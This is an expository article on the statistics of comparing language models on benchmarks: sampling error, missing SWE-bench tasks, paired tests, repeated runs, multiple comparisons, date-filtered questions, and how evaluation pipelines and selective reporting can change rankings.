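Two models can be scored on different numbers of questions even when both answered every question they were given. Some tasks don't run on a particular evaluator's computers, a full benchmark may cost too much, and some evaluators count only questions published after a model's training data ends. The score from the smaller sample is less precise, and one model may get an easier mix of questions than the other. A random subset mainly reduces precision, because its mix differs from the full benchmark's only by chance, while a subset chosen by convenience, date or failure can also differ systematically.

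### How much precision a smaller sample loses

The standard error of a score, √(p(1 − p)/n), shrinks only with the square root of the number of items, n. At 75% accuracy, it is 1.98 points with 477 items and 1.94 points with 500. Losing 23 items therefore barely affects precision, and any serious distortion must come from which items are missing.

If two models answer separately drawn random subsets of questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Suppose both score about 75%, A on 2,000 questions and B on 200. Their standard errors are 1.0 and 3.1 points, and the standard error of the gap is 3.2 points. Testing A on unlimited questions would only reduce this to 3.1, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from B's small sample.

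On GPQA-Diamond, the standard error of about 3 points at 77% accuracy gives a 95% interval from about 71% to 83%. Epoch AI's scores for a gpt-oss model ranged from 74% to 80% across different settings. Every setting used the same 198 questions, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain much of this spread, even though it lies inside the interval. Variation between repeated runs was about as large and is the likelier explanation.

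### The missing tasks in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding tasks, but published scores often cover fewer. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives several examples:

| Evaluation | Tasks used |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 at launch | 477 |
| Epoch AI | 484 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 489 |
| Anthropic, later releases | 500 |

A score of 75% on 477 tasks corresponds to an average of 357.75 solved tasks. If the model had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full benchmark would be 357.75/500, or 71.55%. If it had solved them all, its score would be 380.75/500, or 76.15%. The same worst-case bounds apply to missing responses. OpenAI published the lower bound for GPT-4.1, whose score drops from 54.6% to 52.1% if the omitted tasks count as failures.

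OpenAI omitted 23 tasks whose reference solutions did not reliably pass on its infrastructure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists all 23, and seven of them come from one project, the plotting library matplotlib. If OpenAI had instead omitted 23 tasks at random, the uncertainty would be much smaller. The standard error for estimating the 500-task score from a random 477 tasks would be the ordinary standard error multiplied by √(1 − 477/500), which gives 0.4 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 74.2% to 75.8%.

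Epoch AI checked how much its own 16 exclusions actually distort scores. Excluding these tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved every other task and none of these. GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on a public leaderboard that uses all 500 tasks and would have scored 59.8% without the 16, so it must have solved them at close to its usual rate. Models had also solved 11 of the 16 tasks at least once, in various runs on an earlier version of the leaderboard. This is good evidence that Epoch AI's exclusions are mostly harmless, although the score comparison covers only one model and the evidence doesn't cover OpenAI's different list.

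In September 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* announced that OpenAI had fixed its infrastructure and now reported results on all 500 tasks. GPT-5's score fell from 74.9% at launch to 72.8%, and the new GPT-5-Codex scored 74.5%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding*. Comparing GPT-5-Codex with GPT-5's launch score would put the new model 0.4 points behind, although it was 1.7 points ahead on the full benchmark.

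If GPT-5's results on the original 477 tasks had stayed the same, it would have solved only about seven of the 23 restored tasks, which would make those tasks much harder for it than the rest. But the two scores come from separate runs, so some of the fall could be due to random variation or a change in setup. Setup can affect the score more than the missing tasks do. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold, the program that lets the model use tools, changed GPT-5's score on this benchmark by up to 11%.

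OpenAI used the same 477 tasks for all its models, so its comparison of GPT-5 with o3 was unaffected. Comparisons between companies are harder because OpenAI omitted 23 tasks and Anthropic omitted 11 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The two evaluations shared between 466 and 477 tasks, depending on how many omissions overlapped. OpenAI named the tasks it omitted, so anyone with task-by-task results for another model can rescore it on OpenAI's 477. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* provides such results for 134 systems on all 500 tasks.

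Missing tasks matter more as scores get closer together. When Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, stopped testing new models on SWE-bench Verified, the top three scores it had recorded were 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2% (Vals AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). First and third place were four tasks apart. A model that scored 97% on 477 tasks could score anywhere from 92.5% to 97.1% on all 500.

Some subsets are far smaller than the benchmark's published size. SecBench, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks in the audit by Berriche and colleagues, has 47,910 questions according to its paper, but its creators released only 3,000. Berriche and colleagues used the 661 of those that were multiple-choice and in English. A model's score on those 661 is weak evidence of how well it would do on the short-answer questions or those in other languages.

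### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question usually gives a more precise result than comparing their overall scores. Suppose models A and B both attempt 500 items:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 340 | 40 | 380 |
| A wrong | 25 | 95 | 120 |
| Total | 365 | 135 | 500 |

A scores 76% and B scores 73%. Treating the two scores as independent gives the gap a standard error of

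√((0.76 × 0.24 + 0.73 × 0.27) / 500) = 2.8 points

This is too high because it allows for one model getting an easier set of questions than the other, which can't happen here. The paired standard error uses the difference d between the two models' scores on each item. The difference is 1 on the 40 items that only A got right, −1 on the 25 that only B got right, and 0 on the other 435. Its average is 15/500, or 0.03. The average of d² is 65/500, or 0.13, so the variance of d is 0.13 − 0.03² = 0.1291. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives

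√(0.1291 / 500) = 1.6 points

The improvement comes from the covariance between the two models' results:

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

Models tend to succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the same hard ones, so the covariance is usually positive. In the example, the correlation between their results is 0.66. Miller recommends publishing this correlation with the scores, because readers can then calculate the paired standard error without the item results:

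SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −2.4 to 8.4 points unpaired and from −0.2 to 6.2 points paired. Even the paired comparison doesn't quite establish that A is better. McNemar's test, which uses only the 65 items where exactly one model was right, leads to the same conclusion, with a p-value of about 0.08.

If model A has results for 500 questions and model B for only 477 of them, the evaluator can make a paired comparison on those 477.

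### Running each question several times

A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, and according to Epoch AI, evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs on small benchmarks such as GPQA-Diamond. More runs do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from GPQA-Diamond having only 198 questions.

Miller separates the two sources. If V is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, W is the average variance between attempts at the same question, and each question is run K times, then

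SE = √((V + W/K) / n)

Only W is divided by K. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. For a benchmark of 198 questions, this gives the following standard errors.

| Runs per question | Standard error | If each answer counts as a separate question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |
| 2 | 2.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 8 | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |
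| 32 | 2.1 points | 0.6 points |

The last column shows the mistake of treating 32 runs of 198 questions as 6,336 independent results. The correct standard error can't fall below 2.05 points however many runs there are. To calculate it, the evaluator averages each question's runs, then applies the usual formula to the 198 averages. Clustered standard errors, with each question as a cluster, give the same result.

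The limit applies to generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy concerns only these 198 questions, so V drops out of the formula, and the evaluator can make the uncertainty as small as they like with enough repeats.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove run-to-run noise. For example, suppose a model's chance of success on a set of true-or-false questions is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so a 51% chance of success becomes certain success and a 49% chance becomes certain failure. The variance between attempts disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error of a single run is unchanged, and repeats can no longer reduce it.

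### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. With few questions, the approximation can be poor. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. If it gets 19 right, the interval runs from 85% to 105%.

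Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often such intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100%, simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and calculated intervals by several methods. With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, were also too narrow.

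They recommend two alternatives for a single score. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that all accuracies are equally likely and updates on the results, gives almost the same range here. For GPQA-Diamond at 77%, the Wilson interval is 71% to 82%, so the choice of method hardly matters at that size and score.

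Comparisons between models have the same problem. In the simulations, paired and clustered intervals based on the central limit theorem also contained the true value less than 95% of the time on small samples, while Bayesian versions came close to 95%. The Bayesian method for unpaired comparisons works even when the models answered different numbers of questions, and it gives the probability that one model is better than the other. Like the other unpaired methods, it assumes that neither model got an easier mix of questions.

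### How many questions a comparison needs

Power is the chance that a comparison detects a real difference of a given size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ at the usual 5% significance level, a paired comparison needs about

n = 7.85 × Var(d) / δ²

items, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the bell-curve values for 5% and 80%. For models A and B above, Var(d) is 0.1291, so reliably detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,130 items. With 500 items, they could reliably detect only a gap of about 4.5 points. A result that isn't significant on 500 items is therefore weak evidence that two such models are equally good.

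Miller calculates in one example that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The example assumes no run-to-run noise and a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores, which each have a variance of 1/12. Under these assumptions, the variance of the difference is 1/12, not the 1/9 Miller uses, so the correct number is about 727. But if each model answers each question only once, with the run-to-run variance from Miller's earlier example, the comparison needs about 3,600 questions. A minimum of 1,000 is therefore reasonable for benchmarks with repeated runs but too low for many without them.

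Repeated runs are most useful when nobody can add questions. Miller calculates that running each model 10 times instead of once on a 198-question benchmark lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the slip corrected, the gap falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points. Either way, if these assumptions are roughly right, a benchmark the size of GPQA-Diamond can't reliably separate models that are 2 or 3 points apart.

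### Comparing many models

A leaderboard compares many pairs of models, so some gaps will look significant by chance. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, published in August 2026, Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. In 19.2% of the simulations, at least one of the six pairs appeared to differ significantly, although each test was supposed to have only a 5% chance of a false alarm.

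The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, and in the simulation it reduced the rate of false alarms to 4.2%. Another option is to start with a single test of whether the models differ, using a repeated-measures analysis of variance, and to compare pairs only if that test finds a difference. The test gave a false alarm 5.2% of the time.

Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards. One of those three was so close to the threshold that it fell just short of significance under a second defensible method.

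In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied a similar correction to nine models' published scores on MMLU's 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas used an unpaired test. Some of the three gaps might have been significant in a paired test, since the models probably got many of the same questions wrong.

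When models have answered different but overlapping sets of questions, a statistical model can adjust for the mix. Mandujano Reyes writes the score of model m on question i as

s = μ + α_m + δ_i + γ_im

where μ is the overall average, α_m is the model's advantage, δ_i is how easy the question is and γ_im is the remaining noise. Suppose one model missed 50 questions that the other models found hard. The estimates of δ for those questions show that it had an easier test, and the estimate of its α falls accordingly. The adjustment assumes that an easy question is easier by the same amount for every model, and that the missing answers would have followed the same pattern as the rest. It can't correct for a model that lost precisely the answers it would have got wrong. The MMLU-Pro comparison doesn't test this use of the method, because all six models answered every question.

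### Questions from different dates

Some benchmarks add new questions regularly so that evaluators can test a model only on those published after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. LiveCodeBench does this with problems from programming contests, each labelled with its contest date. This helps prevent memorised answers from raising a model's score, but models with different cutoffs are then scored on different questions.

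Suppose two equally good models solve 80% of the problems from the first half of a year and 60% of those from the second half, with 200 problems in each. The older model's cutoff is at the start of the year, so it is scored on all 400 and gets 70%. The newer model's cutoff is in the middle of the year, so it is scored on the last 200 and gets 60%. The newer model appears 10 points worse only because its problems were harder.

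*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports that LiveCodeBench's later contests are harder. It used between 713 and 1,055 problems per model, dated May 2023 to April 2025. To separate memorisation from difficulty, it compared each model with control models whose cutoffs came after the last problem. A drop in the controls' scores at another model's cutoff could therefore only come from a change in the problems. If a model's score drops 15 points at its cutoff and the controls' scores drop 8 on the same problems, memorisation might explain the remaining drop of about 7 points.

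For GPT-4o, the comparison covered about 207 problems from the 160 days before its cutoff and 194 from the 160 days after. If a model solves about half of these problems, the standard error of the difference between its scores in the two periods is 5 points, so even a 9-point drop could be due to chance.

Later questions can also be easier. *Test of Time* (2025) generated questions from research papers over 26 months and found that some models did better on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. It suggests that a growing number of trivial papers may have made the later questions easier, but it does not establish the cause.

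New models often have too few questions dated after their training cutoff for a useful score. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of dated numbers in Norwegian law, set a minimum number of questions for testing whether models give outdated values. Of the models in that test, only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B met the minimum. Questions dated after a cutoff also tended to have more earlier values that a model could confuse with the current one, so a higher error rate on them would not necessarily be due to the cutoff.

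An evaluator can give every model the same questions by applying the latest training cutoff in the group to all of them. *CGBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about clinical genetics, did this with Claude Sonnet 3.7's cutoff of November 2024. GPT-4o's precision on one task was 0.393 before that date and 0.267 after it, with margins of 0.033 and 0.114. The later figures match 4 right answers out of 15, so the sample was probably tiny. The drop, which *CGBench* calls modest, is only about as large as its standard error and may not be real.

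Pooling several time windows gives a larger sample, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the combined sample may span a model's training cutoff or mix different kinds of task. It recommends reporting results by window to show current performance, and adding a fixed set of tasks if readers need to see a trend. This is sensible because difficulty changes between windows, so scores on fixed tasks are easier to compare over time. Fixed tasks may leak into training data, though, so fresh ones are still needed to measure current performance.

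The evaluator should also set the dates before seeing the responses. *FinCutBench* (2026), which estimates where a model's financial knowledge ends, bases its date limits on which months have questions. Missing responses don't change these limits, and the calculation uses only windows with every required question and response. A model's failures therefore can't shift the test towards months where it did better.

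### Averages over different benchmarks

The same problem arises when someone averages scores across benchmarks and some models have no score on some of them. OpenAI's developer page for GPT-5 has a table of five reasoning benchmarks with several blank cells. OpenAI doesn't average the rows, but a reader who did would get these results:

| Model | Benchmarks with a score | Average of available scores | GPQA-Diamond |
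|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 5 | 50.1% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 36.8% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1 | 50.3% | 50.3% |

GPT-4.1 nano has the highest average, although it has the lowest score on the only benchmark all three models were tested on. The other two models' averages include Humanity's Last Exam, on which they scored 8.7% and 5.4%. GPT-5 nano's average also includes FrontierMath, on which it scored 9.6%.

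Averaging only the benchmarks that every model took removes this distortion, but here it leaves only one benchmark. With more overlap, an evaluator could estimate each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of the models that took it and adjust the averages, as with individual questions. Counting a missing score as zero would be wrong, because it may mean that nobody ran the test.

Averaging ranks instead of scores also makes a model's position depend on which other models are included. HELM, the Stanford evaluation library, ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that each one beats, averaged over 16 groups of tasks called scenarios. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found that removing a low-ranked model could change which model came first.

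Removing one model can change how the others rank by mean win rate. For example, three models rank A, B, C from best to worst on three of five scenarios, and B, C, A on the other two. A beats both rivals on three scenarios and neither on the other two, so its mean win rate is 60%. B beats one rival on three scenarios and both on the other two, so its mean win rate is 70% and it ranks first. If C, which ranks last overall, is removed, A moves into first place because it beats B on three of the five scenarios.

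### The case for small fixed subsets

According to Perlitz and colleagues, a full HELM evaluation in 2023 could cost more than $10,000 or take more than 4,000 hours of GPU time per model. They argue that much of this was unnecessary. In HELM's results for 37 models, they found that a tenth of the examples in each scenario gave nearly the same ranking as the full set. With a 400th of the examples, the models still fell into the same small groups.

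Dropping whole scenarios was much less safe, because a different choice of scenarios would probably have changed the ranking and the winner. An evaluator who needs to save money should therefore keep every scenario and use fewer examples from each. Perlitz and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring models often switched places even with every example included, so a small subset of examples can show that a model is near the top but not that it is first.

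Smaller sets can be better for some purposes. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied how well results from small models predict which training data will work best for larger ones. They ranked MMLU's subjects by how far apart models' scores were, relative to how much a single model's score fluctuated late in training. Small models' scores on the 16 highest-ranked subjects predicted the larger models' order 2.6% more accurately than their scores on all of MMLU. Some of the discarded subjects probably added mostly noise, since the 20 lowest-ranked included half of the 20 subjects known to have wrong labels on at least 5% of their questions.

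This supports using selected subsets for decisions during development, but not as a substitute for the full benchmark. Heineman and colleagues chose the 16 MMLU subjects that best separated models, so a score on those subjects doesn't estimate a score on all of MMLU. The selection may also work less well for models unlike those used to make it.

If the full benchmark is too expensive to run, the best way to compare models is usually to test them all on the same random subset, drawn from every kind of task. Every model then gets the same mix of tasks, and the evaluator can make paired comparisons. In the earlier example, 500 shared items gave a standard error of 1.6 points. With a new random subset for each model, each would need about 1,470 items for the same precision, so the shared subset costs about a third as much to run.

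## When these choices change which model comes first

Whether a filter, an extractor or a denominator rule changes which model comes first depends on how unequally it affects the models and how far apart their scores were beforehand. It can change every score by tens of points without changing the ranking, or change the average score very little and still put a different model first.

### The condition for a reversal

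Choose any procedure as the reference, for example one that keeps every question, uses a hand-checked scorer and counts unusable responses as wrong. Under some other procedure, model m's reported error rate is

e_m = r_m + c + s_m

Here r_m is the model's error rate under the reference procedure, c is a shift common to all the models, and s_m is a further shift specific to model m. The gap between two models is then

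e_A − e_B = (r_A − r_B) + (s_A − s_B)

The shift common to both models cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The models change order only if the difference between their specific shifts has the opposite sign to the reference gap and is larger in absolute value.

Suppose model A gets 20% of 1,000 questions wrong and model B gets 23% wrong. A second evaluator scores the same answers using a key with 40 wrong entries, all on questions that both models answered correctly, which adds 4 points to both error rates. The evaluator's extractor also misses 35 of A's other correct answers, and a lenient matching rule accepts 10 of B's wrong answers. The second evaluator therefore reports error rates of 27.5% for A and 26% for B, which puts B first.

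| | Model A | Model B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference error rate | 20.0% | 23.0% | A by 3.0 |
| Common shift | +4.0 | +4.0 | |
| Specific shift | +3.5 | −1.0 | |
| Reported error rate | 27.5% | 26.0% | B by 1.5 |

The specific shifts differ by 4.5 points, which is more than the original gap of 3. If the extractor had missed only 15 of A's answers, the shifts would have differed by 2.5 points and A would still lead by half a point. The reference procedure may not be correct, so a reversal shows only that the two procedures rank the models differently.

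If no model's specific shift is larger than d in either direction, a gap of more than 2d cannot reverse. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) compared model families' scores on a selected set of items with their scores on the full benchmark. On HellaSwag, Gemma models lost 0.5 points on average and Llama models lost 1.5, so the selection favoured Gemma over Llama by about a point, which could reorder near-ties but little else. Similarly, when *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked 15 models on a summarisation task with three different prompts, most of the changes in rank were among mid-range models with similar scores.

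The condition also explains why FrontierMath's revision raised all models' scores but kept a similar ranking, while Math-Verify raised the average model's score by less than 5 points but moved some models by 200 places.

Even a large lead can reverse. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026), 7 of 15 pairs of models changed order between languages. GPT-4o was 35.6 points ahead of GPT-5.4 in English but 11.3 points behind in Spanish.

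### Ten models on a common harness

In their cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues directly tested how far the whole pipeline affects rankings by ranking the 10 models on each benchmark's original pipeline and again on their common harness. The questions, reference answers and intended skills stayed the same. The harness standardised nine settings wherever the task allowed: the prompt template, chat formatting, decoding settings (such as temperature), token limit, stop sequences, extraction rule, scoring rule, denominator rule and aggregation rule.

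Nine of the 10 models, all except GPT-5.4, moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose by three to seven places on all eight benchmarks, largely because the original pipelines had misread or failed to elicit its answers.

The rankings changed most on MMLU-CS, the computer security part of MMLU. Primus-Nemotron, one of the models specialised for cybersecurity, fell from first place to eighth, and the other three specialised models dropped three to six places. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from sixth to first. The condition above accounts for these changes when the common harness is the reference.

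| MMLU-CS | Primus-Nemotron | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the common harness | 24% | 10% |
| Error rate on the original pipeline | 13% | 30% |
| Shift | −11 | +20 |

The shifts differ by 31 points, more than twice the 14-point gap on the common harness. The average shift across all 10 models, also 14 points, does not affect the order. On CTI-Bench, GPT-OSS fell five places even though the average score changed by only 1.3 points.

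Berriche and colleagues summarise the changes with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The first column of numbers below compares the original rankings with those on the common harness.

| Benchmark | All settings changed | Only prompts and generation changed | Only extraction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
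| MMLU-CS | −0.47 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| SecEval | 0.03 | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| AthenaBench | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| SecBench | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| CTI-Bench | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| SECURE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| RedSage-Bench | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| CyberMetric | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

To check whether luck in the choice of questions could explain the changes, they resampled the questions 5,000 times and reranked the models each time. Each of the 35 moves of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the resamples. The 95% intervals for all eight correlations also exclude 1, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because chance swaps between closely matched models also pull a correlation below 1. They also held the original ranking fixed, so the check leaves out the noise in the original scores. This matters most for MMLU-CS, which has only 100 questions and a margin of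 error of about 7.5 points on the common harness. A 31-point difference in shifts is still far too large for noise to explain.

The full comparison cannot isolate the effect of answer extraction, because the prompts and the models' responses changed too. The last two columns of the table come from a follow-up analysis that partly separates these effects. It applied the same simple search pattern to the old and new responses, so any change in ranking had to come from the responses. It then scored the new responses with both the pattern and the harness's language-model judge, which isolates the effect of changing the scorer. On five of the eight benchmarks, changing the responses affected the ranking more than changing the scorer did. This was clearest on AthenaBench, where changing the scorer had almost no effect on the ranking.

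The rerun still doesn't measure the effect of the benchmarks' own extractors, because it uses the pattern as a substitute for them. Rankings based on the pattern correlate with the original rankings at 0.78 to 0.95 on seven benchmarks, but at only 0.53 on CTI-Bench. The rerun also doesn't measure the effect of filtering, because both rankings use the same questions.

The common harness is also only one of several reasonable pipelines. Berriche and colleagues identify four choices with defensible alternatives: how to extract answers, whether unreadable responses count, whether to give partial credit, and whether to score written answers or option probabilities. On one task, models have to name the group behind a cyberattack. A threat analyst could argue for accepting only the right group or for also giving credit for related groups. Qwen3.6 scored 32% under the first rule and 62% under the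 second.

### Trying many defensible rules

If several rules are defensible, an evaluator can apply each one and see whether the conclusion stays the same. Statisticians call each combination of choices a specification and the full set of results a specification curve or multiverse analysis.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, tested how consistent model rankings are across the parts of a cultural values benchmark. Its 224 short scenarios each offer two legitimate courses of action, and a model's score is how often it picks, for example, the more secular one. They ranked 20 models separately for each of four roles, such as adviser or agent, and for each of seven themes. They used Kendall's W to measure how well the rankings agreed, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

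The specifications combined three choices: whether to remove a duplicated row, whether to average scenario by scenario or pool all valid responses, and whether to exclude scenarios with fewer than five valid responses. These choices give eight combinations, and the reported total of 48 seems to come from applying each combination to six results, four of which appear below. The last column shows the value that random rankings would exceed only 5% of the time.

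| Rankings compared | Lowest W | Highest W | Chance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across roles, obedient–emancipative scale | 0.716 | 0.741 | 0.373 |
| Across roles, sacred–secular scale | 0.504 | 0.514 | 0.373 |
| Across themes, obedient–emancipative scale | 0.631 | 0.651 | 0.219 |
| Across themes, sacred–secular scale | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.219 |

Rankings agreed more than expected by chance under every specification. They also did so when Didenko and colleagues replaced refusals and unreadable responses with the most common answer instead of dropping them, which changed W by at most 0.005.

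The rules affected only one duplicate row out of 225 and about 2% of the responses, so they could change little here. This result doesn't show that they would be harmless on a benchmark where a model loses a third of its responses. The overall level of agreement held, but some mid-ranked models moved by 9 to 14 places between roles, and T-lite went from 19th to 4th on one scale.

Repeating an analysis with different choices can show which findings depend on those choices. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds. Its main analysis had 18 specifications, which varied the benchmarks and models included and whether unreadable answers were counted as unsafe or excluded. One scaffold, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, significantly lowered measured safety in all 18. Another, in which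 a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, lowered it by 0.8 points in the main pooled result. But that scaffold significantly improved measured safety in 74.2% of a wider set of 384 specifications, so a researcher who ran only one analysis could have reported either direction in good faith.

Changing only the judge's instructions can also determine which model is ahead. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts, keeping the answers fixed while varying the judging instructions across eight setups. On a scale where 50 is a draw, GPT-4.1 mini scored 53.0 to 53.9 in the four setups where the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, and 49.4 to 49.9 in the four where it gave only a verdict. Repeating the default setup moved the score by about a point, so the verdict-only scores are best read as a tie.

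Those repeats make the comparison interpretable. Three identical runs of the default setup put GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models, so a change of four places under new instructions might not be caused by the instructions. *RankShift* (2026), a study of models that convert documents into text, uses a similar baseline. Switching between similar methods of aligning the models' output with the reference reversed the order of two models on a page about 17% of the time. For six of the nine pairs of methods from different families, the figure was 25% to 36%, and only the excess over 17% is evidence that the choice of family matters.

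### Choosing the rules after seeing the results

The same set of specifications can mislead if an evaluator tries them all and publishes the most favourable one. Suppose two models are equally good on average across eight defensible specifications, and the gap between them under any one specification varies with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the gaps are independent and follow a bell curve, the specification that most favours model A will show it ahead by 2.8 points on average. Real specifications overlap, which reduces the effect. If the gaps have a correlation of 0.75, the average lead is 1.4 points. Because all eight specifications are defensible, a reader who sees only the published one can't tell that it was selected.

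*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 ways researchers can inflate results. It uses "hacking" to mean choosing shared settings after seeing the results. Subset hacking means reselecting the questions until the favoured model wins, and harness hacking means picking the evaluation code that suits it. Prompt hacking and runtime hacking do the same with prompts and generation settings. The paper gives examples but does not estimate how common these practices are.

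It classifies prompt hacking as possibly accidental, but not subset hacking or harness hacking. That seems too harsh for harness hacking, because a developer who notices that one harness misreads its model's answers may switch to another and sincerely believe that this corrects an error. The switch still favours the developer's model if nobody checks the competitors' answers as carefully.

*One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models with many plausible prompts and found that most of the models' published scores were above the median across those prompts. It notes that this need not be deliberate, since a developer may simply report the prompt that worked best during development. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tuned the setup for 11 open models and found that the winning configuration's score was too high on average in all four combinations of subject and tuning method.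 Part of a winning score is luck on the questions used to choose the configuration, and that luck doesn't carry over to new questions. An advantage from a favourable extraction rule would carry over, so testing on new questions cannot reveal it.

Developers can also select among models. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite evidence that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform before releasing the best one. They calculate that a lead of about 1.64 standard errors is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test if only one variant was tested, but that the Bonferroni correction for 27 variants raises the threshold to about 2.9. This correction can be too strict because variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In their scenarios, testing 27 similar variants inflates the best score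 only as much as testing 5 to 19 independent ones would.

They then examined 394 gaps between neighbouring models on Hugging Face's old leaderboard. Only three were statistically significant, even without allowing for hidden variants. One of these was no longer significant if the developer had tried as few as three variants. A very small specific shift would therefore have been enough to change the order of most neighbours.

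### One procedure for all, or the best for each

Evaluators disagree about whether fairness requires the same procedure for every model. Leech and colleagues write that using an identical prompt may be unfair because models respond differently to the same wording, but that letting prompts vary gives evaluators another setting to exploit.

Using the same procedure for every model can penalise one for using an unfamiliar format, as the loose extraction rule did with Qwen3-32B on school mathematics. It also leaves open which procedure to use. Gringras gave models the same sycophancy questions in two formats, using each format for every model. GPT-5.2 did best when the questions were multiple-choice, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best when they were open-ended.

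Tailored procedures remove this handicap but favor developers who try more prompts. If a model's scores across prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points, a developer who tries 10 prompts and keeps the best gains about 3.1 points on average. That could erase a 3-point lead held by a competitor tested with a single typical prompt. Real effects can be much larger. On one AthenaBench task, Berriche and colleagues compared a plain prompt, one with worked examples and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The gap between a model's best and worst scores was as large as 40 points, with a median of 7.

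Tailoring can also give models unequal resources. According to Leech and colleagues, when Google launched Gemini, it compared a Gemini score based on a majority vote over 32 answers with a GPT-4 Turbo score that used no such vote. Tools matter at least as much. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that o4-mini scored 74% on MatSciBench, a materials science benchmark, with tools and 38% without them.

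A uniform procedure shows what happens if a user swaps one model for another in an existing system and changes nothing else. If the test uses that system's own prompt and extractor, an answer the extractor can't read is a real failure for that user. A tailored procedure shows what each model can do when it is set up well, which is more relevant to a company building a new product or a regulator assessing what a model is capable of. A generic uniform benchmark is a poor guide to either, because its format doesn't match any user's system and suits some models better than others.

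For the second question, the comparison is fairest when the evaluator gives every model the same tuning budget, tunes on separate questions and fixes the settings before the test. Each model can get the same number of prompts, tokens and hours, and the evaluator can still apply one standard for what counts as a correct answer. Leech and colleagues agree that models should get similar effort on training settings but warn that similar effort is hard to define. Ten prompts written by people who know one model well may be worth more than ten written for another model by people who don't know it.

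## What to report so that scores can be compared

If evaluators publish the counts behind a benchmark score, readers who prefer another scoring rule can usually apply it themselves, so evaluators don't have to agree on the best rule. A minimum report has nine lines, each of which exposes a particular error.

| What to report | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version and a list of the items used | Treating the effect of a revision as progress between models |
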